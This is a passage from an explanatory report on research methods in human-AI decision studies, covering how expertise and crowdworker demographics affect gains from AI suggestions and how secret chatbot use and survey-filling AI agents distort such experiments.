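On four-fifths of the items, right suggestions raise the novice's accuracy from 65% to 95%, which adds 24 points to the overall score. They raise the expert's accuracy only from 92% to 95%, which adds 2.4 points. On the remaining fifth, wrong suggestions lower the novice's score by two points and the expert's by 4.4. The expert gains less from right suggestions and loses more from wrong ones because the expert would already get more of the items right without the AI.

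The expert would have to correct at least 70% of the wrong suggestions to break even. The novice benefits without correcting any, because keeping 95% of the right suggestions already gives 76% accuracy.

If the AI is instead right 90% of the time and the expert's habits stay the same, the expert reaches 91.5% accuracy, a small gain. At 95%, the expert gains even without correcting any mistakes. However, a better AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, as they perhaps were with IBM's stronger assistant. If the expert corrects only 40% of the 90%-accurate AI's mistakes, the expert's accuracy is 89.5%, again a slight loss.

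Real experiments also show that skill affects results, even among crowdworkers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. In both tasks below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
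| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

People gained more from the AI on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the birds (nine) because they had been so poor at spotting fakes. But they used the AI better on the birds. To reach 90% accuracy, they must have corrected at least 63% of its wrong suggestions, even if they kept every right one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. If domain experts resemble the bird classifiers, they will gain from assistance, though by a different amount from novices.

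The same pattern appears in their wider analysis of 106 experiments. They express each gain over people working alone in standard deviations, so that studies with different measures can be compared. The average gain was 0.74 where the AI alone was better than the people and 0.40 where the people were better. Part of that difference comes from the quality of the AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of human skill alone.

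### The evidence in favour of crowd samples

Political scientists have tested crowd samples by running the same experiments on different people. Coppock took 12 survey experiments that other researchers had conducted on random samples, mostly of the American population, and repeated them on Mechanical Turk in 2015. In a typical experiment, some participants read an argument or information about a subject such as gun control, immigration or free trade, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of participants who hadn't. Coppock kept the materials and questions almost identical, so the main difference was who took part.

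The 12 experiments gave 40 pairs of effects, and the effects in the original samples had a correlation of 0.85 with those on Mechanical Turk. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction as the originals. Coppock also repeated three of the experiments on new national samples, where the effects had a correlation of 0.96 with those on Mechanical Turk.

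These averages might have matched by luck, with differences between groups cancelling out. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, checked this by comparing effects within 16 groups defined by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party. They used 27 pairs of experiments, including Coppock's. The paper's total of 101,745 survey responses counts some people several times. A later correction, *Errata*, gives 69,599 observations in the analyses and leaves the estimates unchanged.

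Out of 393 comparisons between a group on Mechanical Turk and the same group in a national sample, none produced significant effects in opposite directions. In 59 of them (15%), the effects differed significantly in size, while chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. The samples therefore weren't interchangeable, but they usually led to the same conclusion.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples agreed mainly because the treatments affected most kinds of people similarly. In the formula, the effects in the groups were nearly equal, so the groups' shares hardly mattered. Critics who dismiss an experiment because its Mechanical Turk workers were unusual therefore also need a reason to think that the unusual characteristic changes the effect.

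### Does this carry over to AI assistance?

Critics do have such a reason when the groups differ in skill. An argument about free trade can shift a novice's opinion and an economist's by the same amount, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If suggestions raise crowdworkers from 60% to 82%, they can't also add 22 points to the score of an expert who starts at 90%, however the expert uses them. This limit matters less for a gain as small as IBM's, which an expert starting at 90% could in principle match.

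The replications also didn't measure skill. They recorded education, but an opinion experiment has no correct answers, so nobody can be better at the task. Both samples consisted of members of the public, so the agreement between them supports applying a crowd result to other non-experts, but it has little bearing on experts such as radiologists or network engineers.

Samples agreed less when researchers expected a treatment to affect groups differently. For Krupnikov and Levine's study of such treatments, Coppock reports a correlation of only 0.41 between results from Mechanical Turk and those from another online sample. AI assistance is such a treatment if its effect depends on skill.

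Coppock's statistical tests for unequal effects were also weaker than the article first stated. According to a correction, also titled *Errata*, a test with 500 people per condition had about a 61% chance of detecting variation in effects between individuals if its standard deviation was 0.2, and a 15% chance if it was 0.1. Since the treatments typically moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, the tests would usually have missed variation half as large as the effect. The close match between samples is better evidence than these tests that the results hold for other people.

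Carelessness could make the difference between crowdworkers and experts even larger. Lai, Chen and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, 2021) note that when the AI imitates something people already do well, an improvement may only mean that crowdworkers made fewer mistakes, possibly from inattention. A reminder of the right label helps someone who was skimming the messages but is unnecessary for an attentive specialist.

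The opinion experiments may better predict how suggestions affect ambiguous labels, such as those in the New York conversations, where the effect was more like persuasion than correction. Nothing obvious would keep experts from shifting as far as crowdworkers did.

The newest evidence doesn't fit the skill model neatly. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Crowdworkers tended to benefit less than other participants, but if they were simply less skilled, the model would predict that they benefit more.

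But the other participants aren't necessarily experts, and they may have had different tasks, tools and reasons to try hard. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and warn that such characteristics overlap across studies. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found no significant difference between crowdworkers and others. In both analyses, people gained more where the AI alone was better than they were, as the model predicts. Being a crowdworker seems to be a poor substitute for a measure of how well someone can do the task.

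Results from one year's participants can also fail to hold for the next year's. Peyton (2020) repeated pre-pandemic experiments during Covid-19 and found effects in the same direction but smaller, partly because the participants had changed. The results of a 2021 experiment on Mechanical Turk may therefore not fully hold even for the people who do such work today.

### How often researchers study crowdworkers

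Lai and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers on people making decisions with AI, many of them about medicine, criminal justice or finance. They found that the participants were rarely experts, even though many of the tasks called for expertise. They consider it unclear whether results from crowdworkers would hold for judges or doctors.

A newer count suggests that little has changed in the research most relevant to over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 studies that measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty used laypeople or crowdworkers, and only half of the 22 acknowledged the limits of using laypeople or tasks outside their expertise.

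Other parts of the literature include more experts. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, 164 of the 370 effects (44%) came from crowdworkers. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report evaluations of AI systems, found that three of 13 language technology papers with user evaluations had recruited domain experts. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies of systems that explain their output and found that 35 of the 57 that reported participants' knowledge of the subject used domain experts. The other 64 didn't report it, so readers can't tell which population their results describe.

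Sample size may explain some of the difference between these fields. Two-thirds of the explainability studies had fewer than 100 participants, while the reliance studies averaged about 309. Researchers can recruit 40 doctors more easily than 300. But a study with few experts can easily miss a difference of a few points between how experts and non-experts handle wrong suggestions.

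## Do demographic imbalances among crowdworkers change the results?

Mechanical Turk workers were younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public. Characteristics like these affect how people label subjective material, such as offensive comments, although the average differences tend to be small. Researchers know less about whether these characteristics change how people respond to AI suggestions. In the largest such experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Annotators in that experiment missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules.

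### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Amazon published no demographic figures on Mechanical Turk workers, so researchers had to survey them. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a 30-second questionnaire every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. They paid five cents per response and received responses from 39,461 people. Of these, 75% lived in the US and 16% in India, and no other country had much more than 1%.

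The survey overstated India's share of workers because Indian workers were more likely to take it. Workers could answer once a month, so the researchers could see who kept coming back. They estimated that an Indian worker's odds of taking part were 1.46 times as high as other workers', and that India's true share was 10–14%. Gender and income had no detectable effect on participation, so the figures for them didn't need the same correction.

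Desmond and colleagues cited this survey when they warned of a gender imbalance, but 51% of its workers overall were women. The imbalance was within countries. Women made up 55% of the American workers, which implies about 39% of the rest.

The workers were also young, with 60% born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans. US crowdworkers had a median household income of about $47,000, $10,000 below the national median. Only 12.5% lived in households that earned more than $100,000, less than half the national share.

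The survey didn't cover education or politics, but some individual studies did. The American workers who rated material for *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) included more liberals than moderates or conservatives, and 59% had at least a bachelor's degree. A Census Bureau estimate in *Mintaka* (2022), a paper on a set of questions for testing AI systems, puts the figure for the general population at 32%.

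Samples from the platform could differ considerably from its workforce. Men made up 48% of the misinformation raters, but 58% of the 400 question writers who answered *Mintaka*'s demographic survey. The American sample in *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022), a study of chatbots that make human-sounding claims about themselves, was 62% male. People aged 30 to 49 gave 68% of its responses, although they make up a third of American adults.

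Part of this variation came from workers' freedom to choose their tasks, and part from the time of day. Difallah and colleagues found that about 90% of workers were American at midnight UTC, but only about 45% at 10 a.m., when most Americans are asleep. They also found that half of the workers left within 12 to 18 months. At that rate, only 6–16% of those on the platform in mid-2017 would still have been there four years later. Researchers therefore have to ask their own participants about their demographics, because a survey from 2017 is a poor guide to who took part in an experiment in 2021.

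### How other platforms compared

*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, then Mechanical Turk's main rival. In most of the countries, more than 60% of the workers were men, and women were the majority only in the US and the Philippines. At least 30% of workers in every country had a bachelor's degree or higher, with the largest shares in India and the Philippines. Because the gender balance varies so much by country, a warning that crowdworkers are mostly male or mostly female is of little use unless it specifies the country.

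This survey also shows how a quality check can change the mix of people. Posch and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from each country and discarded those that failed an attention check. That left 1,497 responses from the US but only 877 from Indonesia. The survey was in English, so some Indonesians may have failed because of the language rather than carelessness.

Moving a study from Mechanical Turk to Prolific may not change the sample much. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 people from each platform and merged the two groups because their demographics were so similar.

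*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used Prolific's filters to recruit raters by gender, ethnicity and age, but the platform's categories didn't always match the study's. To find East Asian raters, for example, the study selected both "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern". It also required at least a technical or community college education, so its sample could be balanced on gender, ethnicity and age and still exclude everyone with less schooling.

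### Demographics and subjective labels

People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is offensive or whether a moderator has treated two users fairly. On such questions, changing the mix of annotators can change the labels even if everyone is careful and no AI is involved.

Lerner and colleagues tested this with pairs of often toxic comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned. One might attack Catholics, for example, and the other might say much the same about women. Annotators decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Each of the 1,000 annotators judged 20 pairs from a pool of 1,500, which the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

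Age, politics and education predicted people's opinions, but gender did not. The table shows each group's odds of saying unequal treatment would not be unfair, relative to a comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.01 |
| White | Non-white | 0.94 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85* |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81* |
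| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 |
| High school education | At least a bachelor's degree | 0.79* |

*Statistically significant.

By these figures, older annotators were more likely than younger ones to want the two comments treated alike. The paper's discussion reports the opposite, but the size of the age difference is the same either way.

We can use the formula for the error from a skewed sample to estimate how much this kind of imbalance matters. Suppose graduates say 30% of the time that unequal treatment would not be unfair. With an odds ratio of 0.79, people with a high school education would say so about 25% of the time, a gap of 4.7 points. If 59% of the sample are graduates, as among the misinformation raters, compared with 32% of the public, and everyone without a degree answers like the high school group, the error is 0.27 × 4.7, or about 1.3 points. Most researchers who want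 the public's average opinion could accept an error of that size.

Individuals disagreed far more than groups did. Lerner and colleagues measured disagreement on each pair of comments with

u = 1 − sum of p²

where p is the share of annotators who chose each of the four possible answers. The measure is zero when everyone agrees. Its median was 0.56, which is the value when ten people split six, two and two. Odds ratios so close to 1 can explain only a little of this, so knowing an annotator's age and education wouldn't help much in guessing their answer to a particular question.

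The researchers also trained models on each group's labels. A model usually predicted its own group's opinions no better than models trained on other groups did. This again suggests that demographics are weak predictors of individual judgements. But Lerner and colleagues also cite work by Fleisig and colleagues on hate speech, in which knowing annotators' demographics greatly improved predictions of their individual ratings.

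The difference may arise because demographics matter most when a comment is about the annotator's own group. Lerner and colleagues cite a study that found annotators were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own minority group. In other work they cite, minority annotators reacted more negatively to certain topics, such as police brutality, and were more likely to flag comments as harassment. Averaging over thousands of comments on many subjects can hide such differences.

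Even a perfectly representative sample may not help a minority group if the project uses majority votes. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and its members recognise an insult that everyone else misses. If five randomly chosen people label each comment, the chance that at least three of them belong to the group is less than 1%, so the project would almost always record the comment as harmless.

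Lerner and colleagues gave smaller groups more influence by training a separate model on each demographic group's labels and weighting the models equally. The combined models predicted the opinions of people at the intersections of these groups, such as older women, better than a single model that weighted every label equally. But they no longer estimate the public's average opinion. Researchers have to decide whose opinion the labels should represent before they can say whether a sample is unbalanced.

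Google paid American crowdworkers to judge whether answers from LaMDA, an early chatbot model, were safe. Of these workers, 27% had a graduate or professional degree and 4% were 65 or over. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not fully reflect the model's users.

### An experiment on catching an AI's mistakes

None of this tells us whether demographics change the way people respond to AI suggestions, since groups that label differently may still respond alike.

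Beck and colleagues studied how 2,784 American annotators on Prolific responded to suggestions. The annotators checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand to control which were wrong. The errors imitated ones that a language model had made on similar tables. Each suggestion was either right or wrong according to reference labels made by experts.

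The experiment varied three features of the task, which gave eight conditions:

- Some annotators had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their pay of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accuracy here means the share of these suggestions that an annotator judged correctly. Annotators who spotted a wrong figure got credit even if they didn't replace it with the right one.

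Having to supply a correct figure, rather than only mark errors, made annotators more reluctant to reject the AI's suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only marked errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. Annotators who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have judged each figure on its own, or may already have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change.

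Accuracy was low for a task with objective answers. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected every suggestion without reading the tables would have scored 57%. The annotators scored only about ten points higher. They spent about as long on each table whether the suggestion was right (55 seconds) or wrong (54 seconds).

### Attitudes to AI mattered more than demographics

Some of the annotators answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative attitudes rejected more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age, ethnicity and time spent, and they concluded that attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance.

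Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people chosen to match American adults on age, sex and ethnicity, but only 1,230 of them returned for the annotation task. The researchers filled the remaining 1,554 places with other Prolific users, so more than half of the final sample had no attitude score. These late recruits performed about as well as the people with favourable attitudes to AI, and therefore worse than the average returning participant. Those who returned may have been more conscientious than most, and the final sample no longer had the demographic balance of the first survey.

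The advantage of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose sceptics accept 25% of wrong suggestions and reject 35% of right ones, while enthusiasts accept 40% of wrong suggestions and reject 25% of right ones. On Beck and colleagues' seven tables, the sceptics would score 71% and the enthusiasts 66%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the sceptics would score about 66% and the enthusiasts 74%. With these invented rates, sceptics do better only when more than 40% of suggestions are wrong, and an AI assistant with that error rate would be very poor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a company with a good AI assistant should hire sceptics.

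The results for demographics were mixed:

- Men were more accurate than women and rejected fewer right suggestions.
- Annotators aged 35 and over accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those under 35, but only the 35–54 group was significantly more accurate.
- Black annotators were less accurate than Asian Americans and accepted more wrong suggestions. White annotators also accepted more wrong suggestions than Asian Americans, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

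Young people were over-represented on Mechanical Turk. If the age result held there, experiments on the platform would have somewhat overstated how often people in general accept an AI's mistakes.

But the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether any of these demographic groups responded differently to AI. Men may have been more accurate because they trusted the suggestions more appropriately, or because they would have read the tables more accurately anyway. Differences in education or in experience with such tables could likewise explain the results for ethnicity, and the researchers didn't control for either.

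The finding on attitudes has a similar weakness, because people who are wary of AI might also be more careful readers. But they rejected more of the right suggestions as well as more of the wrong ones, which looks more like distrust than careful reading.

### Errors that demographics don't explain

Annotators caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typos, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for which emissions count, even though those rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

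An annotator can catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but catching an error of definition requires knowing, for example, that a figure covering only some of a company's facilities isn't the company's total. An annotator who doesn't know this may find the suggested number in the table and conclude that it is right.

Annotators had even more trouble with a table from the phone company BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted the suggested figure, although it was correct. To see that it was correct, they needed to know the difference between "market-based" and "location-based" emissions, two ways of counting the emissions from the electricity a company buys. Beck and colleagues write that crowdworkers are unlikely to know this and that domain experts might behave quite differently.

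A sample that matched the American population on age, sex and ethnicity would probably have had about the same difficulty, since few people of any age know how to account for purchased electricity. A small group of sustainability accountants might have found the BlackBerry table easy, even if they didn't represent the public.

### What researchers should record

For tasks with correct answers, each person's accuracy without AI is the most useful thing to measure. A researcher could have everyone label 20 items before seeing any AI suggestions, including some items that require subject knowledge. A few questions about attitudes to AI are also worth asking, preferably some days before the task so that they don't influence it. Age, sex and ethnicity cost almost nothing to collect on a platform such as Prolific. Beck and colleagues recommend them as a second-best option because they may be linked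 to traits that nobody thought to measure.

For subjective labels, the characteristics to record depend on the material. Politics, age and education are sensible defaults, given Lerner and colleagues' results. If the comments are about religion, the researcher should also ask about annotators' religion and try to recruit enough members of each faith to compare them. Publishing every annotator's label, not just the majority label, also lets others check whether one group was consistently outvoted.

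If an AI suggests the subjective labels, researchers need both sets of measurements and a group that works without suggestions. They can then compare how far the suggestions move each demographic group's labels from those it gives unassisted. Comparing only the assisted labels would confuse the groups' original opinions with their responses to the AI.

Such comparisons require large samples. To detect a six-point difference between men's gain and women's, the IBM experiment would have needed about 180 people per condition, split evenly between men and women, instead of the 45 needed to detect a six-point gain overall. The number quadruples because each gain is estimated from half the sample, and the difference between them carries the uncertainty of both. Detecting a three-point difference would have required about 720 people per condition. Few studies can recruit enough people to do this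 for more than one or two characteristics, so researchers should choose them before they start recruiting.

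## Did crowdworkers do the work themselves?

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some crowdworkers have secretly used chatbots to do their tasks. Recent estimates range from 1% of submissions on one research platform to 84% of participants in a small survey on Mechanical Turk. In an experiment on AI assistance, secret use usually makes the assistance look less helpful than it is, because it raises the scores of people supposed to be working without AI. There is almost no evidence on how often domain experts secretly use chatbots.

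IBM published its experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so its workers could not have used it. The timing of later experiments, including the one on the New York conversations, does not rule this out.

### How secret AI use hides an assistance effect

To measure an assistance effect, researchers need a group that really works without AI. Suppose people score u on average without AI and v with the assistant under test, which makes the true effect v − u. If a share s of the unassisted group secretly uses an equally good AI, those people also score v, and the group's average rises to (1 − s)u + sv. The experiment then gives

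measured effect = v − [(1 − s)u + sv] = (1 − s)(v − u)

If the true gain from AI assistance is 10 points and 40% of the unassisted group secretly use AI, the measured gain is 6 points. The required sample also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of the unassisted group who secretly use AI. At 40%, the IBM experiment would have needed 125 people per group instead of 45.

The formula assumes that the secret users gain as much from AI as everyone else. If they are the weakest labellers, they gain more, and their secret use hides more of the effect.

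Matters get worse if the secret AI is better than the one under test. With w for the score of people who use it,

measured effect = (v − u) − s(w − u)

IBM's workers scored 72% alone and 78% with the strong assistant. Suppose a modern chatbot would have raised their score to 92%. If 30% of the unassisted group had secretly used one, that group's average would have risen by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to 78%, and the measured gain from the assistant would have been zero. With more secret users, the assistant would have appeared to lower scores. This could realistically happen to any team that tests a small in-house model while its participants have a leading chatbot open in another tab.

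People in the assisted group may also consult a chatbot. If the same share does so in both groups, and those in the assisted group ignore the assistant under test, their scores cancel out and the measured effect is again (1 − s)(v − u), however good the chatbot is. But people who already have suggestions have less reason to look elsewhere, so the measured effect probably lies between the values given by the two formulas.

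Secret chatbot use would hide part of the AI's influence on ambiguous material. If some of the unassisted annotators of the New York conversations had asked a chatbot, their 40% overlap with GPT-4's suggestions would be inflated, and the suggestions would have changed people's labels more than the experiment showed. The unassisted annotators' labels would also have been a less independent test of GPT-4.

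### The first estimate, from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made a widely cited early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, for $1 a summary.

Existing detectors of AI-written text worked poorly. One recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on summaries written by people for a 2019 study and 320 written by ChatGPT. In tests it was right 99% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be.

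The researchers also logged keystrokes and pasting to check these results. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it marked ten as AI-written.

The estimate of 33–46% is therefore plausible for that task, but with so few summaries, the margin of error widens the range to 20–61%. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that the estimate might not apply to other tasks, especially those that are harder for chatbots. A chatbot can also save several minutes on a summary, whereas IBM's workers needed only nine seconds to label each message, so copying each one into a chatbot would have saved them little or no time.

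### Newer measurements

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform donated their chat histories, which the paper matched with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Only 1% of the submissions involved ChatGPT, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of these workers had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

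This method doesn't rely on confessions or on guesses about writing style. But it misses the use of other chatbots, and the workers who secretly used ChatGPT most may have declined to share their histories. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably cheat with it more than the average worker does.

Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, which are answers within fixed limits rather than free text. Choosing one of 21 labels is a bounded response, so crowdworkers can get assistance with annotation too.

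Studies that ask for written answers find higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. Despite measures to deter them, about 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't written. These participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. According to the paper's simulations, this much undetected cheating can shrink effects by 10% and increase the required sample size by up to 30%. The simple dilution formula gives similar figures, 9% and 21%.

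In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used AI in some of their survey work. This is consistent with Guntuku's 1%, because someone who used a chatbot once in 100 studies would count as an AI user in the survey but barely affect Guntuku's figure. To apply the dilution formula, researchers need the share of people who use AI in their own experiment.

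Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute privacy survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, either for admitting they used AI or for copying and pasting in a suspicious pattern. If the same shares of a study's control group secretly used an equally good AI for labelling, a true 10-point gain from AI assistance would shrink to 9.2 points on Prolific and 1.6 on Mechanical Turk.

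*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI use. The other 56 may have had honest workers or may not have looked closely. Among the most experienced researchers, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some of the others missed it.

### AI agents and other false participants

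An AI agent can fill in a whole survey with no person present, unlike a chatbot that a crowdworker asks for help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. That result shows what an agent can do, but not how many are in use on the platforms.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

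Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common such agents might be. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that almost no human failed but many agents did. They then counted the online participants who failed at least one.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one test |
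|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The in-person group makes this comparison unusually informative because its members were known to be human. On several other tests, more than 16% of these people failed, and a researcher without such a group might have wrongly attributed those failures to AI. The table still gives only an upper limit on how many agents these tests could detect, because people who paste text or look up answers can fail too. The tests may also miss people who only improve their own answers with a chatbot.

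Suspect responses changed the survey's results. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

A larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its automated check flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. The check detects only automated software, so its rates are lower than those of tests that also catch people who paste in answers.

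Prolific funded this comparison and supplied the checking tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders can't verify the results because they can't access the tool. But Zhang and colleagues, whose affiliations are all academic, also found the lowest rate on Prolific and by far the highest on Mechanical Turk.

### Older problems, and how they distort the effect

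Online samples had false participants long before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people share ways to get into paid surveys, and Facebook posts selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Some apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Xu and Malkin found closely related IP addresses among 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants and none of their Prolific participants, which may mean that some people on Mechanical Turk were working together or running several accounts.

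In the Prolific-funded comparison, differences in quality between human participants mattered several times as much as agents or chatbot use. Platforms that recruit their own members did better on almost every measure than marketplaces that pass on participants from other suppliers. They also cost less per usable response, despite their higher prices.

In experiments on AI assistance, careless workers can make the effect look smaller or larger than it is. If they click at random and ignore the suggestions, they score the same in both groups and dilute the effect, just as secret AI users do. But with pre-annotation, they may accept every label unread, which can make the AI look much more useful than it is.

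Suppose 10% of participants don't read the messages. Without assistance, they pick one of 21 labels at random and are right about 5% of the time. With pre-annotation, they accept the AI's label, so if the AI is right 80% of the time, they are too, a gain of 75 percentage points. If everyone else gains five points, the measured effect is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 75, or 12 points, which is more than double the gain for attentive annotators.

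Careless workers can therefore make an experiment exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance, while workers who secretly use chatbots can hide it. If an experiment has both, the two errors may cancel out, but researchers can't count on that.

### Do screening, fair pay and experience solve the problem?

Defenders of crowd research argue that careful recruitment still yields good data. The low rates on Prolific and Guntuku's 1% support this view. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, a few researchers said that workers use AI less when they get fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time.

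The usual signs of a reliable worker offer limited protection. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms but still flagged 84% of the people on Mechanical Turk. Guntuku's results suggest one reason. Researchers almost always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when they had banned AI, so a worker could use a chatbot regularly and keep an excellent record.

Fair pay alone doesn't stop workers from using AI either. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both platforms, and the Mechanical Turk workers who summarised medical abstracts in 2023 earned about the same by the researchers' estimate. That is far above Mechanical Turk's median pay in earlier logs. Better pay may still help, but these studies didn't vary it. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered experiment on the economic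 causes of AI use, with about 3,000 participants, that runs until the end of December 2026.

The platform seems to matter more than the worker's record or the rate of pay. Mechanical Turk's closure on 30 September 2026, two months after it stopped accepting new customers, does not resolve whether workers did the work themselves in studies that collected data there between 2023 and 2026.

### Countermeasures

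*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of countermeasures, a randomised experiment with 720 Prolific workers in July 2023. Participants summarised medical abstracts, as in the earlier study. Without any countermeasure, an estimated 28% used AI. Directly asking workers not to use it reduced this to 24%, and showing the text as an image, which prevents copying, reduced it to 22%. Combining the request with either the image or disabled copying and pasting reduced it to 16%.

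The measures had drawbacks. Among summaries classified as human-written, those from people who received the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's key terms. Images are also less of an obstacle now, because chatbots can read screenshots.

Xu and Malkin tried similar measures with less clear results. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none for using it, compared with 8% without the request, but chance could explain a difference that small. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to questions that called for a sentence.

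Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is easy but misses most of those who did. In the 2023 experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who showed the most reliable signs of AI use admitted it. Unusually fast answers are also a poor guide. Researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues often treated them as a sign of AI use, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

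AI use is harder to detect in annotation than in surveys, because an annotator who clicks a label leaves no text for a detector to analyse and pastes nothing back. Researchers can record whether annotators copy the message or leave the page, but many honest people do that too. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste something, far more than the share most recent studies identify as AI users.

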